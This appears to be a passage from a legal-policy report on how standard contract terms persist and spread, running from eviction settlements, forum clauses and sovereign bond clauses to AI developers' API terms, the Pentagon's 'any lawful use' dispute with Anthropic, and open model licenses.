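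One attorney's remark is weak evidence, and Summers doesn't compare the forms from before and after the change. But the account is plausible, because a firm that uses the same form in hundreds of cases has good reason to remove terms that judges keep rejecting. It may also explain why Summers describes judges as rubber-stamping settlements while insisting that their approval isn't automatic. Judges will seldom need to refuse a settlement if firms have already removed the terms they would reject.

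The court used this power sparingly. In 2019, three quarters of the tenants in the main analysis gave up all their claims against their landlords in agreements that judges signed. The two-year limit presumably helped some tenants, but the judges adopted it to manage their own work.

### Court forms and the problem of blanks

Summers wants judges to presume against approving settlements of adhesion. Courts would also write their own settlement forms, with help from lawyers for landlords and tenants, and require them whenever one side has no lawyer. The parties could depart from the form for a good reason, such as an unusual deal that includes a new long-term lease. A worksheet would help tenants work out whether they had claims against the landlord.

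Making the forms compulsory is essential to this proposal. The Boston court already has a settlement form that anyone can use, but all twelve firms used their own. Courts in California, Illinois and New Jersey publish forms too.

Summers also warns that existing court forms contain many blanks, which leave them open to capture by attorneys. If a court form had several empty lines under the heading "Other terms," a landlord's attorney could write the same waiver there in every case, keeping the firm's old template terms in the court's document. Summers has no data on how attorneys fill in court forms, but about 85% of the handwritten additions to the firms' own forms favored the landlord.

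Still, blanks can help the weaker side. The firms' forms left the repayment schedule blank, and it was the only term tenants had much say in. Attorneys probably asked tenants about it because landlords gain little from a schedule the tenant can't meet. They had no such reason to ask about a waiver. A good form would therefore leave blank the terms that both sides have a reason to discuss, and print the protections that the drafter would rather leave out.

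Drafters of a model clause for AI contracts face the same choice. An incident-reporting clause might leave blanks for the deadline and the definition of a serious incident. The supplier's lawyer could then fill in 60 days and a definition that covers almost nothing, so the clause would pass the test of inclusion but fail on fidelity.

A clause library is much like the Boston court's optional form. Publishing a good clause saves work for drafters who already want it, but gives others no reason to use it. To reach them, someone has to get the clause into the template that the deal starts from, or persuade someone who must approve the deal to insist on the clause. The US government can do both when it buys AI, but an ordinary business customer can do neither when it accepts a developer's API terms. No judge has to sign those terms before they take effect.

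## Why templates persist and how new clauses enter them

Most tenants in the Boston and Philadelphia studies faced a landlord's attorney without one of their own. That alone might explain why they signed the landlord's form. Companies that sign large contracts, however, have lawyers on staff, hire outside law firms for important deals, and can pay for a few hours' work on a clause that matters to them. If these companies still sign the template's terms, one party's weakness can't be the whole explanation.

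### A gap that lawyers on both sides leave open

Nyarko's *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts* (2019) studies forum clauses, which name the court or arbitrator that will hear any dispute. Leaving one out can be expensive. When the phone company Sprint announced a merger with Nextel in 2004, its regional partners argued that the merger would break Sprint's promise not to compete with them. Their contracts didn't say where they could sue, so they sued in both Delaware and Illinois. According to Nyarko, the litigation became so complex and costly that Sprint ended it by buying eight of its ten partners, one of them for $4.3 billion.

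Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must file their important contracts with it. Nyarko collected 507,852 of these contracts, filed from 2000 to 2016, and used about 49,000 hand-coded paragraphs to train software to find the forum clauses. Only 44% of the contracts had a forum clause, although 75% specified which state's law applied. Even among contracts that named an outside law firm, about a quarter had no forum clause. Most companies used the clause in some of their contracts and omitted it from others.

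So many companies are unlikely to have left out the forum clause on purpose. In one survey of in-house lawyers, most said their companies spent less than an hour negotiating dispute clauses, and Nyarko puts the direct cost at no more than $5,000. The lawyers Nyarko interviewed expected nearly every important contract to have a forum clause. One called leaving it out "borderline malpractice," but some of the lawyers had left it out of their own contracts.

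The consulting company Huron's acquisitions may show how templates persist. In 2007 Huron bought three businesses for between $30 million and $65 million each. Each business had a different law firm, but the same partner at Mayer Brown represented Huron every time. The three contracts are almost identical, down to an unusual heading for the clause on governing law, and none has a forum clause.

### Separating the law firm from its client

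Three contracts prove little, and a company might choose a law firm because it likes how that firm works. Nyarko therefore compared pairs of contracts between the same two parties. Stricter versions of the test also required both contracts to be of the same type and from the same industry. When the law firm was the same, the chance that only one contract in a pair had a forum clause was 13% to 23%, depending on the version. When the law firm changed, that chance roughly doubled, rising by 15 to 23 percentage points. A change of general counsel, the company's chief in-house lawyer, made no clear difference in most versions and a difference of about six points at most.

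Some law firms collapsed during the period, so their clients had to find new lawyers for reasons unrelated to forum clauses. The clients' use of forum clauses changed after the move, which suggests that they hadn't picked their original firms for their forms. If they had, they should have moved to firms with similar forms and kept the same clauses. This test isn't conclusive, because a client in a hurry might not have been able to find a close match. But Nyarko also traced 49 lawyers who moved from collapsed firms to new ones. Those who changed their practice on forum clauses kept their clients about as often as those who didn't, which suggests that the clients weren't paying attention to the clause.

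Nyarko also examined whether the two law firms in a deal bargained over it. Public filings contain the final contract but don't record who wrote the first draft, so Nyarko had to infer the drafter. For each deal between two law firms, software compared the first tenth of the contract with agreements that each firm had worked on in the previous year without the other. If the text nearly matched one firm's earlier agreement and clearly differed from the other firm's agreements, Nyarko treated the firm with the match as the drafter.

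The first tenth of a contract is mostly introductory matter and doesn't include the forum clause. This avoids the overlap that weakened the Philadelphia study.

New contracts had a forum clause 87% of the time when the drafter's earlier agreement had one, and 15% of the time when it didn't. Whether the other firm normally used forum clauses in its own drafts made almost no difference. Nyarko concludes that lawyers virtually never bargain over whether to include one.

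This is probably right for the deals in the comparison, although nobody observed the negotiations. The method also selects deals that stayed close to an old form, at least in their opening pages. Contracts that the lawyers rewrote from the start, where bargaining seems most likely, would be less likely to qualify. A reader with 35 years in international business objected that companies routinely discuss such clauses, in response to a favorable review of the study on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. But the reader was referring to clauses on governing law, which most contracts in the study did have.

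### What happened when the law changed

During the period, the US Supreme Court made forum clauses more valuable. Starting in June 2011, it narrowed the range of states where someone can sue a company without its consent. In December 2013, it told federal courts to enforce forum clauses in all but the most exceptional cases. Law firms published notes advising clients to consider adding the clause.

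Nyarko used the trend before each change to forecast how common the clause would have been without that change. The actual figures stayed within the forecast range. Nyarko also tested clauses that chose a court outside both parties' home states, where the rulings should have mattered most. These clauses did not become more common relative to clauses that chose a home court.

However, clauses choosing a court were already spreading throughout the period, and Nyarko was looking for a break in that trend. Contract lawyers might also have taken years to act on the rulings limiting where companies could be sued, because those rulings came from injury cases, and the data stop in 2016. In *Contractual Evolution*, a later study of takeover contracts, Jennejohn, Nyarko and Talley (2022) argue that terms do evolve in response to new laws, court rulings and economic shocks. Templates therefore seem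 to change, but slowly.

Lawyers also bargain hard over some terms. Nyarko cites an American Bar Association study of company takeovers in which large buyers evidently got better terms. About half of the contracts barred the buyer from claiming indirect losses when its market value was less than ten times the purchase price, but only about a fifth did when it was more than 200 times the price.

So the forum results are probably a poor guide to how a supplier's lawyers would treat a promise to report AI failures. Such a promise could lead to lawsuits and bad publicity, which makes it much more like a term on losses than a forum clause. If a buyer put it in the first draft, the supplier's lawyers would probably notice.

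### Why a better clause can fail to spread

Inattention may explain why a clause is missing, but lawyers sometimes keep wording they know is inferior. *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)* (Kahan and Klausner, 1997) explains this by two benefits of using a common term. Learning benefits come from past use, because courts have already ruled on the wording and lawyers have found its mistakes. Network benefits come from other people using the same wording now and in the future, which produces more rulings and saves everyone from studying an unfamiliar text. A drafter who switches to a new clause gives up some of both benefits and has to do extra work, such as writing the clause and explaining it to clients.

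One can write this as a simple condition. Let *a* be the advantage of the new clause in itself, *b* the network benefit when everyone else uses the same clause, *L* the learning benefit of the old clause, and *s* the switching cost. Let *x* be the share of other deals that the drafter expects to use the new clause. The drafter gains from switching if

> a + bx − s > L + b(1 − x)

which is the same as

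> x > ½ + (L + s − a) ÷ 2b

Suppose that, per deal, *a* is $6,000, *b* is $10,000, *L* is $1,000 and *s* is $3,000. Then *x* has to be above 0.4:

| Share of other deals expected to use the new clause | Value of switching | Value of keeping the old clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $3,000 | $11,000 |
| 40% | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| 100% | $13,000 | $1,000 |

If every drafter switched, each would have $13,000 instead of the current $11,000. But a drafter who switches alone gets only $3,000, so nobody switches first.

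A coordinator might cut the switching cost to $1,000 by publishing a model clause, which would lower the threshold from 40% to 30%. A lone adopter would still get $5,000 instead of $11,000, so the coordinator also has to convince drafters that others will switch. It could do this by getting users with just over 30% of the market to commit in advance, which would give the rest a reason to follow.

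The result is very different if the clause burdens the drafter. Suppose it costs the drafter $10,000 and is worth $16,000 to the other party, leaving them $6,000 better off together. With *a* at −$10,000 and the cheaper model clause, *x* would have to exceed 1.1, which is impossible, so the drafter would refuse even if every competitor had adopted the clause.

The other party could offer to pay for the switch, but the first drafter to switch would lose $22,000, more than the clause is worth to the other party. Once everyone else had switched, the loss would be only $2,000, and a small payment would be enough. Even then, the parties might not agree to a payment. Several lawyers told Nyarko that they wouldn't adjust the price of a deal in return for a forum clause, because a new price needs separate approval, although they would trade one such clause for another.

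These numbers are invented, and real drafters don't make such calculations. The condition also can't explain the missing forum clauses because, as Nyarko points out, companies that leave out a clause don't form a network and have no wording to learn from. Nyarko thinks the more likely causes are inattention and law firms' weak incentive to fix a problem whose cost falls on the client. Adding the clause to a few law firms' templates might be enough to close a gap of that kind.

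The law firm that drafts a contract doesn't always control its wording. Nyarko notes that Kahan and Klausner studied terms protecting corporate bondholders in a takeover and found that law firms had no measurable influence after accounting for the underwriter, the bank that sells the bonds. Anyone coordinating a change to those terms would have needed to persuade the banks.

### How a new clause entered government bonds

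Government bonds are the best-documented case of a coordinated change. Countries have no bankruptcy court, so a government that can't repay its bonds has to ask the holders to accept less. Bonds under New York law traditionally required every holder to consent to new payment terms, so a few holdouts could refuse and demand full payment. *The Strategy of Boilerplate* gives this requirement as an example of a term that lasted a long time even though many people considered it inefficient.

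A collective action clause lets a large majority of bondholders bind the rest. An International Monetary Fund progress report describes New York bonds that included such clauses from March 2003. *Innovation in Boilerplate Contracts*, by Gulati and Stephen Choi, uses bonds from 1995 to early 2004 to examine what led to the change. It finds that parties may adopt a standard term without preferring it, and that the change came through an "interpretive shock," a new reading of contract wording that upset the common understanding of it. A legal shock therefore seems to have led bond lawyers to change their contracts, although the Supreme Court's rulings had no visible effect on forum clauses. Perhaps the difference was that the bond problem threatened the whole process of restructuring a country's debt.

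Voting on each bond issue separately let an investor block a deal by buying enough of one small issue. A country might have $3 billion of bonds, including one issue of $500 million. If changing the terms requires 75% of the votes in each issue, an investor with $150 million of the small issue has 30% of its votes and can block a deal there. If all the bonds vote together, the same investor has 5% of the votes, too few to block a deal.

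In 2013, the US Treasury convened a working group of officials, lawyers, investors and governments that issue bonds. According to the IMF's *A Stocktaking of the Current International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt* (2025), the group developed "enhanced" clauses that offer three ways of voting:

- 75% of each issue
- two thirds of all the bonds together, plus half of each issue
- 75% of all the bonds together

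The IMF endorsed the main features of the clauses in October 2014. The G20 group of large economies then called on the IMF to promote the clauses and report on their use, according to the IMF's *Third Progress Report on Inclusion of Enhanced Contractual Provisions* (2017).

The clauses spread quickly. The IMF's *Inclusion of Enhanced Contractual Provisions in International Sovereign Bond Contracts* reported that, by value, 60% of the international government bonds issued since October 2014 had them by July 2015, and 74% by October 2016. The 2017 report put the share at about 85%. The IMF's *Fourth Progress Report on Inclusion of Enhanced Contractual Provisions* (2019) put it at about 88% and called the clauses the market standard. From June 2020 to June 2025, 98% of new issues had them. (That last figure leaves out euro-area governments, which must by law use their own version.)

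Older bonds kept their old terms, so in June 2020, nearly six years after the IMF endorsed the enhanced clauses, only about half of outstanding bonds had them. The share reached 79% by June 2025, but about half of the bonds still without them won't mature for at least another ten years. The same delay would affect a new safety clause in long-term negotiated contracts, though not in API terms.

The enhanced clauses also helped produce very high bondholder participation in the restructurings since 2020, and the IMF counts only one case of a holdout. The research the IMF cites found no price penalty for bonds with the clauses, so the fear of higher borrowing costs was unfounded.

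We can't tell how much of this success was due to the model text, the endorsement or the regular reports, because they came together. The clause was also easy to promote because it helps the government that issues the bond and most of the investors who buy it. The main losers are investors who hope to profit by holding out.

### A model clause that lenders did not adopt

Bank loans to governments are a useful comparison. When several banks lend together, changing the payment terms usually takes the consent of all of them. In 2021 and 2022, the British Treasury convened a group of public and private experts, who wrote model clauses that would let lenders holding 75% of a loan bind the others to such a change. Two industry bodies, the International Capital Market Association and the Loan Market Association, published the clauses.

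Loan contracts are mostly private, but people in the market told the IMF that lenders had not adopted these clauses. The IMF suggests three possible reasons: no major borrower or lender went first, governments were borrowing more from single lenders, and creditors were reluctant to limit their own voting power.

The lack of a first mover matches the first version of the invented example, where everyone waits for someone else. Creditors' reluctance is closer to the second version, because each lender would give up a veto. The clause would be useless in single-lender loans, which have no minority to bind. The IMF can't say which reason mattered most. Still, the case shows that an expert group, a published text and the backing of industry bodies are not always enough to get a clause adopted.

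### How cheap forms spread bad lease terms

Unenforceable terms spread through Philadelphia leases without anyone having to coordinate it. In *Leases as Forms*, Hoffman and Strezhnev (2021) analyzed about 170,000 leases that landlords had filed in eviction cases from 2005 through 2019. They found many terms that a court would refuse to enforce, and these terms became much more common over time. Such terms can still do harm, because a tenant who doesn't know the law may obey them.

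Hoffman and Strezhnev found that unenforceable terms were more likely in leases for expensive homes and in richer, whiter parts of the city, and that landlords almost never varied their leases from one tenant to another. These findings do not fit the usual explanation that landlords impose the worst terms on the tenants with the least power.

The paper attributes the pattern to shared forms. Nonprofit landlord associations wrote the first ones, and later anyone could get one online for a small fee. Small landlords who had used their own leases, or nothing in writing, switched to the shared forms, which were generally worse for tenants. These landlords may not have been looking for harsher terms, and may have accepted them only because they were in the form.

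The leases all come from eviction cases, so they may not represent the whole city, although Hoffman and Strezhnev tested this in several ways and argue that the sample resembles poor tenants' leases generally. Cheap shared forms are also not necessarily bad, since they spread whatever terms their writers include. Hoffman and Strezhnev cite Meirav Furth-Matzkin's study of 70 Boston leases, in which commercial forms had fewer unenforceable terms than other leases.

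For an unpublished student paper that Hoffman and Strezhnev describe, Nora Crawford interviewed a Philadelphia lawyer whose standard lease had spread widely. His firm sold it cheaply to attract clients, and property managers sometimes took it with them to new buildings without telling him. He had decided not to follow a real estate association's model lease because it drew attention to tenants' remedies in ways the law didn't require. His clients, he explained, "don't want me to tell the other side how to sue us." Landlords treated the lease "like the Bible," so they probably didn't add what he had left out.

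Hoffman later tried to distribute a better form through the same channel. He and a team of law students started the Philadelphia Fair Lease Project, which wrote a model lease that complied with the law, gave it away, and had it translated into seven languages. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, reported that people had downloaded it nearly 130 times. Even if every download led to a signed lease, that would be very few compared with the 170,000 leases in the study.

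Penn Today also reported that at least one local property owners' group had released an improved lease for its members. This could matter far more than the downloads, because the members already get their forms from the group. The article doesn't say how many landlords used the new lease or which terms changed.

The model lease was free and easy to get, so cost can't explain the low uptake. Landlords may not have heard of it. They also had little to gain from switching, since they seldom lose anything by keeping an unenforceable clause. Uptake of the Boston court's optional settlement form had been similarly low.

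### Whom the clause favors

The evidence looks more consistent when sorted by whom each clause favors:

| Whom the clause favors | Examples | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The drafter | Waivers in eviction settlements, unenforceable lease terms | Lasted or spread with little resistance |
| Neither side in particular | Forum clauses | Usually followed the first draft |
| The issuer and most investors | Collective action clauses in bonds | Spread after public bodies coordinated the change |
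| The other side | Promises of repairs in eviction settlements, tenants' remedies in leases | Rare, or left out by the drafter |

Forum clauses belong in the second row only because neither side knows in advance who will sue. Once a dispute starts, the choice of court can matter a great deal. In federal contract cases that Nyarko cites, plaintiffs won 82% of the time if the case stayed where they filed it and 54% if the defendant got it moved, though weak cases may have been more likely to be moved.

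A duty to report AI failures belongs in the first row when a government agency puts it in its own purchase contract, and the evidence that it will stay in the contract is fairly good. In a developer's own standard terms, the same duty burdens the drafter, and the evidence that it will last is very thin. None of these studies followed a private company's template over time to see whether a clause that burdened the company stayed in it.

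The closest cases are mixed. The handwritten repair promises in Boston were one-off concessions, not part of any firm's standard form. Clauses that let a borrower postpone loan payments after a natural disaster are a more hopeful example. The IMF reports that the World Bank, several other development banks and Britain's export credit agency have announced such clauses for their own loan agreements. But these are public lenders with a mission to help, and the borrower repays the postponed sums later, so the clause is meant to cost the lender little. Private lenders and bond investors have accepted similar clauses in only a few deals, involving Barbados and the Bahamas.

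Promises to disclose information are the closest equivalent in government debt to incident reporting. In recent restructurings, creditors have pushed for terms in new bonds and loans that require governments to disclose information about their finances. The IMF sees this as one way to make public debt more transparent, but warns that it takes up government staff and resources. Creditors could press for these promises because the governments needed their agreement to reduce the debt. It will be clearer whether the promises last when the same governments borrow again and no longer need that agreement.

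## API terms and the restrictions they pass to customers

Usage restrictions in a developer's API terms burden the customer rather than the drafter, so the evidence from leases and eviction settlements suggests that they should spread easily and last. They do spread easily. Every business that builds on Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's models accepts a long list of banned and restricted uses, and most can't change it. It is harder to tell whether the restrictions reach the people who use the finished products. The terms also contain almost no safety promises by the developers.

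### One restriction, from Anthropic to a landlord

Suppose a software company builds a product on Claude that ranks rental applications for landlords. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats such a ranking as a high-risk recommendation. A qualified person with the authority to change the ranking must review it before anyone acts on it, and someone must clearly tell the applicant that AI produced it.

The restriction reaches the landlord in stages:

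1. The software company accepts Anthropic's Commercial Terms when it starts using the API. One sentence in them incorporates the Usage Policy by reference and limits the company and its users to uses that comply with it.
2. The policy covers everyone who submits inputs to Claude, including the end users of other companies' products. The landlord therefore has to arrange the review, but has signed nothing with Anthropic and may never have seen the policy.
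3. The software company can close this gap by putting the same requirement in its own contract with the landlord. Anthropic's main terms don't expressly order it to, but they give it good reasons. Anthropic may suspend the company's access if it reasonably believes that a single user is breaking the policy, and the company must pay for lawsuits against Anthropic over such use.
4. The applicant, whom the restriction protects, is a party to neither contract.

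No flow-down clause requires the software company to pass on this restriction. The company may still do so, because omitting it would be unwise. The main terms do require customers to tell their users to check factual statements in Claude's output before relying on them.

OpenAI's terms require slightly more of the customer. Under its Services Agreement of May 2025, the customer must not "permit End Users to" break OpenAI's policies, but can decide how to prevent this. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain a true flow-down clause for a feature that creates synthetic voices. Customers must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, must not deliberately remove OpenAI's markers of AI origin, and must require their own users to follow the same rules.

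The restrictions also vary by developer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid automating high-stakes actions in housing without human review, but they don't require the reviewer to be qualified or the applicant to be told about the AI. If the software company moved its product from Claude to an OpenAI model, it could drop the notice to applicants without breaking OpenAI's rules.

Google uses the same basic device. Its terms for the Gemini API point customers to a separate Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy.

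### Who can act when someone breaks the rules

The main differences between Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms are as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The customer; the policy also addresses its users | The customer, which answers for its users |
| What the customer must pass on | A warning to check outputs; other rules only by implication | Rules on synthetic voices; otherwise it must simply prevent violations |
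| Who may suspend service | Anthropic, if it reasonably believes the customer or a user broke the rules | OpenAI, if the customer broke the rules, the law requires it, or use creates a credible risk of harm |
| What the customer owes the developer | The cost of outside claims over uses that broke the rules | The same, plus the cost of outside claims over the customer's own product |
| What the customer can recover | Usually no more than 12 months' fees | Usually no more than 12 months' fees |

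The OpenAI column follows the May 2025 agreement. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in company policies. An automated summary of that version in ConductAtlas's *OpenAI Business Terms* lists the same limit on damages and much the same grounds for suspension.

The financial terms favor Anthropic. Suppose the screening company pays Anthropic $40,000 a year, a landlord skips the human review, and a rejected applicant sues Anthropic and wins $300,000. The company would probably owe Anthropic the full $300,000 plus the cost of defending the case, because the limit on damages doesn't apply to its duty to reimburse Anthropic.

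Suppose everyone follows the policy, but Claude ranks the applicants so badly that the company loses $300,000. The company could recover at most $40,000 from Anthropic, and none of it for lost profits. It would also have to show that Anthropic had broken a promise, which would be hard because Anthropic provides the service "as is."

The applicant is in an even weaker position, because OpenAI's agreement expressly denies outsiders any right to enforce it. An applicant couldn't use the contract or the usage policy to sue over a decision that nobody reviewed, though housing law might offer a remedy. In practice only the developer can enforce these restrictions, and it may not notice a breach, because a request to rank twenty rental applications looks the same whether or not a person checks the answer afterward.

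Anthropic's terms also provide that they are to be read "with neither party considered the drafter." Courts often interpret an unclear clause against the party that drafted it, and this provision is there to prevent that. A customer who had no chance to edit the terms therefore loses that protection.

### What the developers promise in return

A developer could promise its customers that it will test a model before release, keep certain safeguards in place, or report serious failures. Neither the main text of Anthropic's Commercial Terms nor OpenAI's May 2025 agreement contains any such promise.

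Both documents contain other promises by the developer. Anthropic promises not to train its models on customers' content and to defend customers against certain copyright and other intellectual property claims. OpenAI promises to maintain listed security measures and, once a year on request, to provide its latest audit report on them. It also warrants that its services will match their documentation in all important respects. This warranty could help a customer if the documentation described a safeguard that didn't work, but OpenAI writes the documentation and so chooses which safeguards to describe.

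Anthropic's promise to obey the laws that apply to its service may make some statutory safety duties contractual as well. If a statute requires a developer to report serious incidents, for example, failing to report them would also breach the contract. That contractual duty would end if the legislature repealed the statute.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies each contain one reporting commitment, which is to report child sexual abuse material that the company detects. This commitment covers crimes by users, not failures of the model, and US law already requires online providers to report such material.

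The duties that most resemble incident reporting fall on the customer. Anthropic's customers must promptly notify Anthropic if they believe someone has compromised their account, and OpenAI's must report unauthorized access. Anthropic invites people to report harmful outputs but doesn't commit to telling other customers about them. If Claude gave dangerously wrong advice in one company's medical product, the main terms wouldn't require Anthropic to warn another company with a similar product.

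One would expect this pattern in a template that its owner writes alone. The contract gives a business customer almost no basis for holding developers to careful testing of their models or to publishing the results, though they may well do both.

### How the restrictions change after the customer agrees

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened the incorporated policy under its power to revise it. Its 2025 *Usage Policy Update* limited the high-risk requirements to outputs shown to consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The tenant-screening company would have had a good argument that it was exempt, because its software showed the rankings to landlords.

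The current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. It drops that general limit and applies to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation about an individual. The exempt company would now have to make sure a person reviews the rankings, even though its own contract with Anthropic might not have changed.

OpenAI's change log, which has 14 entries from February 2021 to October 2026, shows that restrictions can disappear in the same way. In October 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval after they submitted an application for review. Two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications, and turned to automated and manual monitoring instead. Two short notices were enough to end a safety step that had applied to every new product. The decisions may have been sensible, since reviewing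 every product by hand would have become impossible.

The latest OpenAI update, announced on October 21 and effective on November 20, 2026, mostly adds detail. It spells out the human-review requirement, adds approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses, and greatly lengthens the clause banning the use of OpenAI's outputs to train competing models. The ban protects OpenAI's business, but OpenAI also defends it on safety grounds, because a model trained this way can gain the original model's abilities without its safeguards.

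Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer with an order form signed by both sides generally kept the policies in force when it signed until it renewed, while new policies applied to a customer who bought through OpenAI's website after a notice period. New restrictions therefore applied to small customers before some of the largest, which is a drawback if the large customers' uses carry more risk.

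### What a large buyer can change

OpenAI's agreement is meant to exclude buyers' templates. It makes any terms in a customer's purchase order "null and void." A retailer that normally requires its suppliers to accept a standard incident-reporting clause can't add one through a purchase order and must persuade OpenAI to agree to a change.

If OpenAI's contract documents conflict, the order form prevails over the main agreement, and the usage policies come last. A line in a signed order form could therefore add a safety duty for OpenAI or cancel a restriction in the usage policies.

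Federal agencies have obtained some changes. Anthropic's Usage Policy still applies in a version of its terms offered through Carahsoft, a company that resells software to US agencies. But the data-protection addendum is the version in force when the order starts, and federal customers have to comply only with federal law when carrying out their duties under it. An older federal version of OpenAI's terms appears to fix the usage policies as of the contract's effective date. The agency must still follow them, but OpenAI can't change them during the contract by editing a web page.

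Both companies also allow larger exceptions. Anthropic's policy lets it tailor the restrictions for some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI may approve otherwise forbidden uses case by case, for a specific partner and under specific conditions. A developer can therefore keep a strict public template while privately agreeing to quite different terms.

### The Defense Department and "any lawful use"

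The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, which went further than an exception. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), but the two sides then failed to agree on how the department could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

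Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion:

- In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts should allow "any lawful use."
- On February 24, Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days. Anthropic, which had already loosened its terms for national security work, refused on February 26.
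- On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.
- On March 6, the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers. In August, a judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

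On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had evidently not decided on the request by November 20, when Morse argued from three earlier cases that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the court rehears the case and reaches a different result, the department may keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work.

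The department was also moving its work elsewhere. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department expected to finish moving its classified systems within weeks. Anthropic might not regain that work even if it later won in court.

### How three words can remove a usage policy

Much of any usage policy bans things that are already illegal, such as fraud and breaking into computer systems. An "any lawful use" clause doesn't affect those bans, but it removes the restrictions that go further than the law, which depend on the contract. For example, a government agency might lawfully buy location data on millions of people and have a model search it for patterns. A contractual ban on mass surveillance could stop that, but an "any lawful use" clause would allow it.

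The buyer's clause is also easy to copy because it needs no definitions and fits any AI contract. A developer that wants to restrict autonomous weapons, surveillance and automated arrests has to define each of them, and negotiators can argue about every definition. Hegseth could therefore apply the buyer's clause to a whole department with one directive. The clause should also last, because it favors the side whose template contains it.

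Outsiders cannot easily tell how far this practice has spread. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

A serious argument for the clause is that legislatures and courts decide what the military may do, so it seems strange for a supplier to add its own limits through a contract that the public can't read. OpenAI accepts part of this argument in its Principles for National Security Partnerships, where it says that democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors," should set the limits on government use of AI. The counterargument is that the law may be years behind the technology, and a supplier that foresees a dangerous use shouldn't have to help with it in the meantime.

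OpenAI's principles keep limits on mass domestic surveillance and the use of force, but define them loosely. The surveillance limit covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic collection and analysis of data, so a program that the law authorizes and constrains might be allowed. The principles require appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but not a human decision on every action. Some limits, such as the ban on systems that automatically trigger decisions about a person's liberty, clearly go beyond a promise to obey the law, but others may in practice come quite close to permitting "any lawful use."

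The appeals court's reasoning creates another difficulty for safety terms. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A restriction written only in the contract wouldn't cause this fear. A developer can enforce a restriction by building it into the model, but then a buyer who disagrees about its meaning has a reason to treat the supplier as unreliable.

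Anthropic's restrictions stayed in its template throughout the dispute, but they no longer limit what the military does with AI because it is using other companies' models. For a safety term like this to keep limiting what a buyer does, the buyer's other possible suppliers would have to insist on it too.

Government buyers can also use their own forms to add duties that API terms lack. For example, an agency that buys under the General Services Administration's AI clause, in effect since October, gets reporting promises that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers in its ordinary terms. The agency can get these promises because it drafts the contract, which is also why the Defense Department could demand "any lawful use."

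### Licenses for models that people can download

All of this works differently for a model that people can download and run on their own computers. The developer has no API to switch off and usually can't see how people use the model. It can only attach conditions to the license that lets people use and share the model.

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), first proposed in 2018, were designed to standardize such conditions. Like open-source software licenses, they let people use, change and share a model, but they add a list of forbidden uses. The OpenRAIL versions require anyone who shares the model or a modified copy to impose the same restrictions on the recipient. In principle, this flow-down clause can carry the restrictions through any number of copies.

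*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff et al., 2024) counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories with licenses that restricted use at the end of 2023. Well-known models with use restrictions included the language models BLOOM and Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers also interviewed people who used the licenses and grouped the clauses by wording. Developers had adapted the restrictions in many ways, and the paper argues for more standard wording, with room for special clauses in fields such as medicine.

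The figure of 40,000 shows that a standard clause can spread without a government or a large buyer behind it, but it probably overstates how many people chose the restrictions. Thousands of hobbyists published modified versions of Stable Diffusion, whose license required them to keep its list of forbidden uses. The flow-down clause succeeded there, which means a few popular models may account for much of the total. The count also measures only whether the terms were included, and people who build new models from old ones sometimes fail to carry them over.

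The total is three years old, and some important developers have since dropped use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a license that banned some uses, including military ones. A month later it released its R1 model under the MIT license, a very common software license with no restrictions on use. In March 2025 it released an updated V3 under the MIT license too.

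The MIT license is also a template, and it has the advantages that Kahan and Klausner described for widely used terms. Companies' lawyers already know it and can approve it in minutes, whereas a list of forbidden uses takes time to study and may rule out a customer's product. A developer that wants its model widely adopted therefore has a commercial reason to choose the MIT license, which has no safety terms. Earlier copies of V3 stay under the old restrictions, but anyone who dislikes those terms can download the newer model.

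## Public clause libraries and incident-reporting clauses

A supplier's promise to report its own failures is most likely to last if it is in the buyer's template. Public bodies in Europe, Australia and the United States have published AI clauses that government buyers can copy into their own templates. These libraries are optional, so their value depends on how many buyers adopt them and what the clauses require.

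### Who wrote the libraries

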